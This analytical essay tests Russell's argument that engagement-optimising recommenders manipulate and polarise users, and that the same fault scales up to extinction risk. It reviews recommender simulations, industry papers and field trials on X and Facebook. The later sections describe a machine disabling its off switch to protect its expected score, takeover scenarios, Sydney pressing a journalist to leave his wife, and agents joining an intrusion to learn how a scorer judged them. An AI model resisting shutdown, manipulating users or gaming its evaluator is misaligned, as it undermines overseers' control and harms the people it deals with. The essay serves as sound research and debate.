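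They tested this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains the learner half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. Always defecting therefore averages −½ a point per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. If only the current round counts, the learner should defect every time. Defecting is the desired behaviour here because cooperation represents giving something up now to improve one's future circumstances, as a recommender would do when steering a user.

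Ordinary short-horizon learners defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although each still counted only the current round's reward. One reason is that the method compares learners after their earlier choices have had time to affect their later rewards. The effect was strongest with large populations and frequent copying. Q-learning also cooperated without any copying in 10 of 30 runs, but only from specially chosen starting conditions.

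Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learned only to predict which article a user would click. Putting an article in the top position always increased that user type's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. In this simulation, a recommender can become more accurate by changing users' interests or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The second route wouldn't support Russell's claim about preference shifts, because it makes the audience more predictable without changing anyone's interests.

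With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Their users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster too. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and it caused less change in weaker ones. This gives some support to Russell's remark that better AI can mean worse outcomes, though only within a simulation that the paper calls "an extremely crude representation of reality".

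The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. It greatly reduced the problem in the small game but did not noticeably reduce the changes in users on the simulated news site.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they run different versions of a recommender for several weeks and keep the one with the best retention, meaning the share of users who return. Even if each version only predicts clicks, the choice between them also depends on their later effects on users. But choosing between two or three versions is a far weaker form of selection than frequent copying among hundreds of learners, and Krueger and colleagues did not test it.

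### The rules that researchers supplied

In these three studies, nobody told the recommender to change its users. With standard training methods and only records of what users had seen and clicked, it learned ways to benefit from changing them. That answers the objection that software can't manipulate people without understanding human psychology. If recommendations shift people's tastes in a way that raises later engagement, and training counts that engagement, there is an incentive to shift those tastes, and a recommender may learn to do it.

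The simulations can't show that real people respond in this way, because the researchers wrote the responses themselves. They also chose different rules. On the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, showing people a topic makes them more interested in it, whereas in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, showing left-wing users right-wing posts makes them keener on left-wing ones. Each rule may hold for some people some of the time, but a steering strategy learned under one could backfire under the other.

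The researchers also chose the size of the response. In the worked example, steering content eventually gets 0.9 clicks a round. If it got 0.65, steering would produce a net gain in clicks only after 21 rounds, and at 0.6 it never would. Real users also talk to friends, read other things and get bored, any of which could undo the change or make it too hard for a learner to detect.

Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system that could learn to tamper will not necessarily do so. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), extends their work to deliberate manipulation. Sparr states that the thesis does not try to prove that tampering is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose their set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate,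 and that real settings may differ. They add that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

Russell co-wrote the 2022 paper that contains that sentence. The cautious wording in his Senate testimony a year later describes the paper fairly, but his unqualified claim there goes beyond it. Supporting that claim would require evidence from feeds in use and evidence that their makers train them over long enough horizons.

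### How far ahead commercial systems are trained to look

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had begun to adopt recommenders based on reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues likewise cited work led by YouTube and Meta, which they said had significantly improved real-world performance. So Russell had grounds for saying that some commercial systems optimize for more than the next click.

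Such systems still seem to have been unusual in 2025. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Pinterest, reports that large recommenders commonly use supervised learning that prioritises immediate feedback, and that the use of reinforcement learning in live systems of this size "remains scarce". The engineers were introducing their own reinforcement learning system, so they had some interest in making it sound novel. But they also give practical reasons for the scarcity. A learner has to explore hundreds of millions of items, and replacing an existing supervised system is costly and risky.

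*MTRec* (2025) describes a common kind of recommender, used on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. The existing model learned from records of whether people clicked on each video. When the researchers added a term meant to capture whether users were satisfied after watching, average viewing time rose by about 7 per cent.

Pinterest's system does use reinforcement learning, but only within a single visit. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained it on simulated visits, rewarding it according to the predicted probability that a user would save each video. They compared it with a short-horizon system in a live test on 40 million users. Videos watched rose by 8.85 per cent, videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent, and saves by 3.69 per cent.

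Looking further ahead brought substantial gains, but the system had little incentive to change its users. Its discount factor was 0.75, so a save ten videos later counted less than 6 per cent as much as an immediate one. In the worked example, that discount makes steering content worth 2.21 clicks and suitable content 2.40, even if the visit never ends. The simulator also kept each person's general interests fixed and updated only the record of recent videos and reactions. Training could therefore reward a good sequence of videos within a visit but not a lasting change in the person's interests. The engineers say they plan to extend the method across visits and over longer horizons.

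Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, say that recommenders' objectives have shifted in recent years towards long-term engagement and retention. Training directly on retention is difficult, because people return long after a recommendation and for many reasons. The team therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later use, and rewarded that instead.

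The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who would do so. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were among the best signs that someone would become more active, while a lot of shallow browsing was often a misleading sign.

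The resulting rewards include saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same visit, with less weight on those further from the original recommendation. A penalty applies if users open an image and leave it within a second, which should discourage some clickbait. Pinterest now uses the approach in its home feed, related images, search and notifications, and Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements in engagement and retention.

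In this system the reward covers one visit, but the team chose it because it predicts a change from occasional to regular use over several weeks. That is different from a change in political views or in what someone enjoys, and it could simply mean that people have found a service they like. The prediction may also be weaker evidence of cause and effect than it looks. Visits longer than five minutes were followed by a return about 2.2 hours sooner, at the median, than shorter ones, but people who already like Pinterest would probably both stay longer and come back sooner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is observational.

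The Chinese video company Kuaishou has come closer to the long-horizon system that Russell describes. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to increase the value of the whole relationship between a viewer and a video's author. Such a system could increase that value by strengthening a viewer's attachment to particular authors. After a live-stream trial aimed at raising revenue, the researchers ran the system on the short-video feed for 20 per cent of users in November and December 2024.

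Average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. The paper equates a retention gain this size with millions of additional active users, which looks far too high. *SaFRO* (2026), a study of Kuaishou's search results, puts the app's daily users at over 400 million, and 0.021 per cent of 400 million is 84,000. The gain may still be commercially worthwhile. But it gives no sign that the system had found a powerful way to change people, and neither measure would show whether their tastes had changed.

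Long-term effects are also hard for the companies themselves to measure. *SaFRO* used a simulator to predict whether users would return the next day because true long-term retention could not be observed in its offline tests, and it describes this as common practice in the industry. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a live test of a model trained partly on users' questionnaire answers, the kind of check that Kleinberg and colleagues recommended. Watch time and reported satisfaction both rose, but the test lasted seven days, too short to detect a gradual change in what people want.

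Russell's claim that the algorithms look ahead is therefore true of some commercial systems, which look ahead anywhere from a few videos to months of use. Results from Pinterest and Kuaishou don't show how Facebook or YouTube train their feeds today. For any of these companies, how far ahead the algorithm looks matters to step 2 only if real users' tastes respond strongly enough to make steering them worthwhile.

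## Do social media feeds in use polarise people or change what they want?

In 2021 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether anyone had evidence for step 2 as Russell states it in *Human Compatible*. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would make people more predictable, but doubted that this was happening yet. People are hard to change, so he expected any gain from making them more predictable to be indistinguishable from noise, or much smaller than the gain from showing them things they already like. He also distinguished new tastes from new information. Someone who discovers a channel through YouTube may click on its other videos, which makes them easier to predict, but they might have liked the channel just as much had they found it earlier.

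Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and former CHAI student, objected more broadly that popular claims about addictive feeds and filter bubbles rested on armchair reasoning. He thought a company's incentive to keep people watching was a good reason to investigate, but that people were treating it as proof of harm. He said that he didn't know whether recommenders were harmful, that even data of middling quality should count for more than theory, and that researchers could get such data through randomised trials and observational studies. Several teams have since published such studies, most of them about X, which was called Twitter until July 2023.

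### Do feeds show people what they value?

Users may have chosen to follow angry people, so a feed full of angry posts doesn't prove that an algorithm is at fault. Studies of YouTube found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected the recommender of leading them there. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared Twitter's algorithm with a feed based only on the accounts each person follows.

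In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see such tweets.

The paper's 2023 preprint reports the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better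 about their own (0.08).

Users still wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer, so on politics the company's measure of success conflicted with its users' stated wishes. That supports step 1 for political content, but there is little sign of the problem in the feed as a whole.

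Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and readers' feelings about either party did not differ significantly between them. A platform could therefore correct the fault in step 1, by giving people what they say they want, and still leave them just as hostile to their opponents.

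CHAI funded this audit, and Carroll and Dragan, who wrote the 2022 paper on preference shifts with Russell, co-wrote it. The audit's conclusions were more cautious than Russell's bolder statements. The team had examined each feed only once and wrote that the changes in readers' feelings might not last.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a Stanford-led team (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked each person about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values in posts from the accounts the person followed. They then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear prominently in X's algorithmic "For You" feed.

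The posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 on a scale from −1 to 1. The algorithm's ranking of those posts correlated negatively with people's values, at −0.150. It promoted posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) but still negative for Democrats (−0.199).

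These correlations are weak, and a mismatch in values doesn't necessarily mean that people dislike their feeds. Someone who puts caring above the security of society may still want to read about crime. When Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. On this account, users who argue with political opponents are shown more posts that they disagree with.

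This explanation is based on little data. The team had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If the 6.8 per cent refers to that total, it amounts to about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the explanation causally, with more data.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from a Stanford institute that helped fund the study, claims more than the paper does. It says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although the likes and reposts in the study suggest the opposite. It also says the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. That would support Russell's remark that better AI can mean worse outcomes, but the researchers did not compare a better algorithm with a worse one.

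X may have since reduced the problem. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of the same content. X had recently given predicted replies a 15-fold boost if the post came from a friend, and Bier said this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. He was describing a product he used to run. If he is right, this is good evidence for step 1, because the weight on replies caused harm that the company's other measures of engagement didn't reveal, and engineers could remove much of that harm by changing the weight.

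Research outside the platforms' own feeds also finds a gap between what people choose and what they value. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again. A company that counts only immediate choices would pick the first kind and might lose customers.

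*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people set how much weight a feed should give to different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. But a good feed may be more than a collection of posts that someone approves of. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about their feeds as a whole, for example by looking for a balance of perspectives. Questions about one tweet at a time, like those in the Twitter audit, would miss this.

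### Do feeds polarise people?

Audits can show that an algorithm picks hostile posts, but not that such algorithms have made societies more polarised, which is the claim in step 3. To test that claim, researchers need to change people's feeds and see whether the people change too. Academics working with Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Their first papers appeared in July 2023, the same week Russell told the Senate that the companies' secrecy prevented large experiments.

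In one of these experiments, researchers replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. People saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less. But surveys between two weeks and three months after the experiment started showed no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). In another experiment, researchers found no evidence that exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook affected polarisation. A third paper reported that reshared posts increased the amount of political news people saw without detectably affecting their beliefs or opinions.

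These results count against the simplest version of step 3, in which the algorithm keeps people hostile and removing it calms them down. They also show that Russell was too pessimistic about large experiments, though his complaint about access was partly justified because the academics needed Meta's cooperation. The trials didn't test his explanation, because they compared existing feeds and did not examine whether an algorithm had learned to make anyone predictable.

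Later researchers found ways to work without a platform's permission. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title. The team recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, a few months before the presidential election.

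A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Before the trial changed anything, such posts made up about 10.6 per cent of what participants saw.

The trial lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut the number they saw by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts, which raised the number by 23 per cent. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

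People who saw fewer hostile posts finished the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more finished 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both estimates are imprecise. Using short surveys inside the feed, the researchers also found that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder, but they found no significant difference in emotions after the trial.

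This is good evidence that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but weaker evidence that engagement-driven ranking does so, because the researchers chose which posts to move. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. But political posts of all kinds got more engagement than non-political posts, so the researchers think X's feed was probably already amplifying hostile posts along with other political posts. This route to polarisation is less direct than the one Russell describes, and it doesn't depend on any change in the user.

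Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's algorithm and asked whether the Meta experiments had missed an effect. Those experiments switched the algorithm off for people already using it. If it had influenced them when they first used it, for example by leading them to follow new accounts, switching it off might not undo that influence.

Researchers ran a trial with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. In the pre-trial survey, 76 per cent were using X's algorithmic feed and 24 per cent had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

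| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

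Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. In the raw figures, 25.2 per cent of people who switched to the algorithm thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

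The change in whom people followed may explain the difference between the two columns. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative political activists. Even in chronological order, their feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts, which could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect even if Facebook's algorithm had influenced users years earlier.

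The difference may also reflect who was in each group. The effects of switching on come from just 1,206 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed before the study. They were older and better educated on average than the other participants, and may also have been more independent-minded or more interested in controlling what they saw. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the characteristics they had measured, but acknowledge that they couldn't rule out the influence of unmeasured ones.

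Whether this counts as polarisation depends on the definition. People didn't become more hostile to the other party, but the shift in opinion seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If Republicans moved to the right and Democrats stayed where they were, the two parties would be further apart on policy. The researchers caution that the sample was too small to measure differences between groups reliably.

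The results only partly fit Russell's account. He told Lex Fridman that the machines push people towards the nearest extreme, so Democrats should move left and Republicans right. X's algorithm did show both groups more posts from activists on their own side. But it also raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups, and the measured change in opinion was in one direction. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on factors such as the platform owner's preferences. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Either finding could occur without an algorithm that makes money by making people predictable.

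Experiments in which people stop using a platform have had mixed results. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In 2020, deactivation reduced people's reported support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments remove friends' posts, group discussions and advertisements along with the ranking algorithm, so they can't show how much the algorithm contributed.

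### Has anyone tested whether feeds make people predictable?

The most distinctive part of Russell's claim is that recommenders make users easier to predict. None of the trials above set out to measure this, and no one seems to have published a direct test of it on a feed in use.

Suppose someone clicks on half of the football posts and half of the cookery posts they see. A platform predicting whether they will click on a given post will be right half the time. If their tastes change so that they click on 90 per cent of football posts and 10 per cent of cookery posts, the platform can be right 90 per cent of the time. It can also raise the click rate from 50 to 90 per cent by showing only football. But its predictions would improve just as much if the person had always had these tastes and the platform had only just learned them.

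A proper test would separate these two cases. A company could randomly assign new users to a feed trained for long-term engagement or one trained only for the next click. After several months, it could show both groups the same random selection of posts and try to predict their clicks, using the same amount of past data for each person. If the first group were easier to predict, the long-term feed would have changed them more. The company would also need to track people who left, because a feed can make its audience more predictable by driving away unusual users, as happened on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site.

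Outside researchers can rearrange posts in a browser or pay people to change a setting, but they can't retrain a platform's algorithm with a different time horizon. Russell's complaint to the Senate about access still holds for this test.

The new accounts people followed in the trial by Gauthier and colleagues are perhaps the nearest thing to evidence for step 2. The algorithm changed whom people chose to follow, and that change seems likely to last after the algorithmic feed is switched off. But Freitas-Groff's point about the YouTube channel applies here too. Some people may have followed conservative activists because they had discovered accounts that suited their existing tastes. And even if their tastes did change, the trial doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to change them rather than changing them by accident.

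Piccardi and colleagues' trial also gives a hint about whether hostility makes users more profitable. People who saw more hostile posts liked 5.46 per cent of posts, compared with 4.48 per cent in their control group, and reshared 1.07 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent. Differences in this direction would fit Russell's argument, but neither was statistically significant. The added posts might also have attracted the extra likes themselves, without changing the people who saw them.

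Kasirzadeh and Evans built their simulation so that posts from the other side make partisans favour their own side more. Researchers have also tested this effect on people. According to Piccardi and colleagues, some field experiments with such content have increased polarisation and others have reduced it.

### What can't short experiments show?

All these trials compared people who lived in the same society at the same time. Suppose ten years of engagement-driven feeds had made everyone in a country 10 degrees colder towards the other party, largely because politicians and journalists had learned to write what the algorithm promotes. Researchers then give half their participants a chronological feed for seven weeks. Both halves still hear the same politicians and read the same newspapers, so the trial may find no difference between them, even though the feeds caused the entire 10-degree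 drop.

On X and Twitter, the algorithm may already affect the chronological feeds used for comparison. If people write angrier posts because the algorithm spreads them, the chronological feed becomes angrier too. The algorithm also influences whom people follow, and so what appears in their chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that the algorithm's long-term effects on content could be larger than the effects they measured.

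Some changes may also be too slow for a trial to detect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the *Nature* trial works, says that deep political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. Opinions about a current event, such as a criminal investigation, can change more quickly. The lack of an effect on partisanship after seven weeks is therefore weak evidence about the effect over ten years.

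Short trials can also exaggerate long-term effects. Piccardi and colleagues describe their result as equivalent to about three years of change in American polarisation. This indicates the size of the effect, but the effect can't repeat with every week of hostile posts, because a weekly loss of 2.48 degrees would come to 129 degrees in a year on a 100-degree scale. People must get used to such posts, recover between visits, or reach a point where they can't become much colder. The researchers surveyed participants the day after the trial ended, so they don't know how long the effect lasted.

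Comparing whole regions or countries could reveal some effects that trials on individuals miss. Gauthier and colleagues say there is substantial evidence that internet access and social media have important negative effects on social cohesion, trust and democracy. But internet access also brings new sources of news, new ways to organise and new audiences for propaganda, whereas step 3 is specifically about harm caused by the algorithm. Testing that across a society would require otherwise similar places that used the same platform with different algorithms for several years, and a company willing to arrange it.

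## Does the argument carry over from recommenders to extinction?

Researchers studying feeds have looked for harms such as anger, regret and political division, whereas Step 4 concerns a machine that could kill everyone. In Russell's account both systems have a misspecified objective, so the large difference in danger has to come from what the more capable machine can do.

### What turns a bad objective into a catastrophe

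Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem allows for unlimited harm, but it assumes a robot that can bring about any state of the world that resources permit. A feed can only choose which post comes next, so however poor its objective, it does damage only through the people who read what it shows them. A machine that threatened everyone would need more power to act than a feed has.

| | Feed recommender | Machine in step 4 |
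|---|---|---|
| Planning | Mostly repeats what has earned engagement before | Works out what to do in situations it has never met |
| Action | Chooses and orders posts | Runs code, spends money, sends messages, hires people |
| Resources and correction | Has no means of getting more computers or preventing retraining | Can foresee that more computers would raise its score and that retraining might lower it |

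Giving a system more ways to act is enough to make a crude objective more dangerous. In ERR's summary of its interview, Russell warns about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent told to make a profit may steal inside information and trade on it, which he thinks could set off a global economic crash. Profit is no cruder an objective than clicks, but an agent that can trade has far more ways to pursue profit than a recommender has to pursue clicks.

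The last row of the table needs the most explanation, because nobody would ask a machine to seize computers or to stop people from switching it off. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the usual explanation, which combines two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a better goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals.

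In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips eliminates the people who might switch it off and turns their bodies into paperclips. In a similar example, which Russell's textbook attributes to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics.

A machine with almost any goal can have a reason to disable its off switch, even if it places no value on its own survival. Suppose it scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.90. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of 0.02, its expected score rises to 0.98. The figures are the same whether the task is making paperclips, proving a theorem or keeping people on a website.

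The machine's objective is still misspecified, because it omits how much people value being able to stop the machine. If disabling the switch carried an extra penalty of more than 0.08, the machine would score better by leaving the switch alone. But that penalty wouldn't cover other ways of avoiding interruption, such as copying itself or misleading its operators. As in Russell's ocean example, people would find another omission after each addition to the objective.

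The calculation shows what would raise a machine's score, but it doesn't predict what the machine will do. If the chance of someone switching the machine off were only 1 per cent, disabling the switch would add 0.01 to its score and subtract 0.02, for a net loss. The machine might also never learn that it can disable the switch, just as a recommender with an incentive to steer its users may never learn how.

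A machine that resisted correction would threaten everyone only if it overcame opposition. In the takeover scenarios Kasirzadeh describes, the machine obtains computers that make it more capable, which helps it obtain more, and each round makes it harder for people to intervene. These scenarios assume that nothing limits this growth, not even companies, governments or rival AI systems. That is a strong assumption, and the recommender example does not support it.

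### Would work on recommenders help?

If recommenders and future machines share a fault, practice fixing it in recommenders should help people fix it in future machines. Vendrov and Nixon argued for this in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. The essay was about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want.

They listed several problems common to both. Intelligence agencies and advertisers constantly try to game recommenders, so a well-aligned recommender would have to withstand more determined attacks than any laboratory could stage. It would also have to learn what people value from limited feedback of uneven quality. It would have to explain its choices to users. Goals such as getting fit or spending more time with friends are much harder to specify than winning a game. Because recommenders have billions of users, researchers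 would find out quickly which ideas worked.

Vendrov and Nixon also estimated how much solving alignment for recommenders would reduce the risk from AI. They started from an existing estimate that doubling the effort spent on alignment would reduce that risk by about 1 per cent. They then guessed that solving the recommender problem would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the larger alignment problem, which gives a reduction in risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. They acknowledge in the essay that the true share could be 0.1 per cent or 90 per cent, and Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. The estimate therefore adds almost no support beyond the list of shared problems.

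The essay admits that success with feeds could backfire. If people came to see their feeds as honest and considerate, they might trust AI in general and let it make more decisions. If the methods that worked on feeds then failed on more capable systems, the overall risk would have increased. Better control would also let companies make feeds more addictive, because they could set the objective to increase anger instead of reducing it.

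Shah was not persuaded. He thought people who cared about alignment should work on it directly. He also thought the comparison missed the main feature of the problem, which is that a dangerous AI system would act deliberately and plan in situations it had never seen before. He said recommenders don't do this.

In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, one of them replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could already produce complex new sequences of actions in a changing world. Shah asked how anyone knew they could do this. He said most reinforcement learning systems he had come across were better described as repeating what had worked before, though some of the very largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, might be exceptions.

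The simulated recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Shah's description fits it better, because it found its strategy by trial and error and had no way of working out what to do in a kind of situation it had not trained on. But its strategy of giving up early clicks to get more later looks like a plan.

The difference between learning by repetition and planning matters most when people try to correct a fault. A system that learns only by repetition would learn to avoid the off switch only after many attempts to turn it off, including some that it escaped and was rewarded for escaping. Its operators would have plenty of chances to notice. A system that plans could foresee being switched off and prevent it the first time. This is why a recommender can do harm for years without becoming uncontrollable, and why we can infer little from its record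 about a system that plans.

Shah's objection concerns recommenders, though, and some other AI systems have since become capable of the planning he found missing from feeds. In July 2023 Russell told the Senate that language models had difficulty devising complex plans, and that managing activity over long periods still required a conceptual breakthrough. In the later ERR interview he describes models that reason before they answer, which lets them do more work on a hard question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated a real intrusion by AI agents in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how an automated scorer judged their work.

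### A goal that nobody supplied

These newer systems are built on language models, and Russell's own account of language models does not fit the King Midas story well. In both of his 2023 Senate statements, he moves from recommenders to more intelligent systems, then says the situation with language models is worse because "we don't even know what their objectives are". King Midas, by contrast, knew exactly what he had asked for, as does a company that trains a feed to maximise clicks.

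Russell's July testimony explains how a language model could acquire a goal that nobody gave it. Developers train it to imitate human writing, and people write to achieve goals such as persuading a reader, winning an election or getting someone to marry them. Russell expects a model to learn such goals as separate "modes", much as a multilingual model learns separate languages. Something in a conversation can then activate one of them. His example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

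Russell himself says in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that the manipulation risk from language models "differs from the corresponding risk with social media algorithms". A recommender manipulates users to get clicks, but persuasion may itself be the goal of a language model that has absorbed the goals of human writers. His explanation of polarisation also changes, because it no longer requires users to become more predictable. A chatbot might argue for climate policies with one user and against them with another because each had activated a different goal.

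The shared-root claim, as Russell states it, leaves out the case he considers worse. A defender could reply that imitation is a misspecified objective, since the developers wanted a helpful assistant but trained the model to imitate human writing. This reply works quite well for Sydney, because if a lovesick person might have written those messages at that point in the conversation, the model did what its training rewarded, and the developers' mistake was choosing that objective. The reply works less well for a model that pursues its own goal even when imitation would lead it to act differently.

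Researchers have studied a related fault, called goal misgeneralisation, in simpler systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as a failure in which a system trained by reinforcement learning keeps its abilities in conditions unlike those of its training but pursues the wrong goal. For example, it might still avoid obstacles skilfully but go to the wrong place.

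Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a thousand buildings and reward it for reaching the post room, which is always at the far end of the corridor. A robot that learns the goal "reach the post room" earns the same rewards as one that learns "reach the end of the corridor", so the rewards give no advantage to the intended goal. In a new building with the post room halfway along the corridor, the second robot drives past it and stops at the far wall.

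*CoinRun* (2023) puts this formally. R is the reward the designers intended, and R′ is the one the system appears to maximise. The system acts like a maximiser of R′ both in training and in the new conditions, but a maximiser of R would act the same way only in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this can happen only if the training was not varied enough, or if some proxy matched the intended goal during training but not later. In the robot's case, the proxy was the end of the corridor.

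The engineers had specified the reward correctly, so they need to change the training, not the reward. If the post room were elsewhere in 100 of the thousand buildings, a robot that went to the end of the corridor would fail in those 100 and be penalized in training. But the engineers have to think of moving the post room. They can't look up a number for the learned goal and change it, as X's engineers could with the weight on replies when they wanted to reduce the effect of angry ones.

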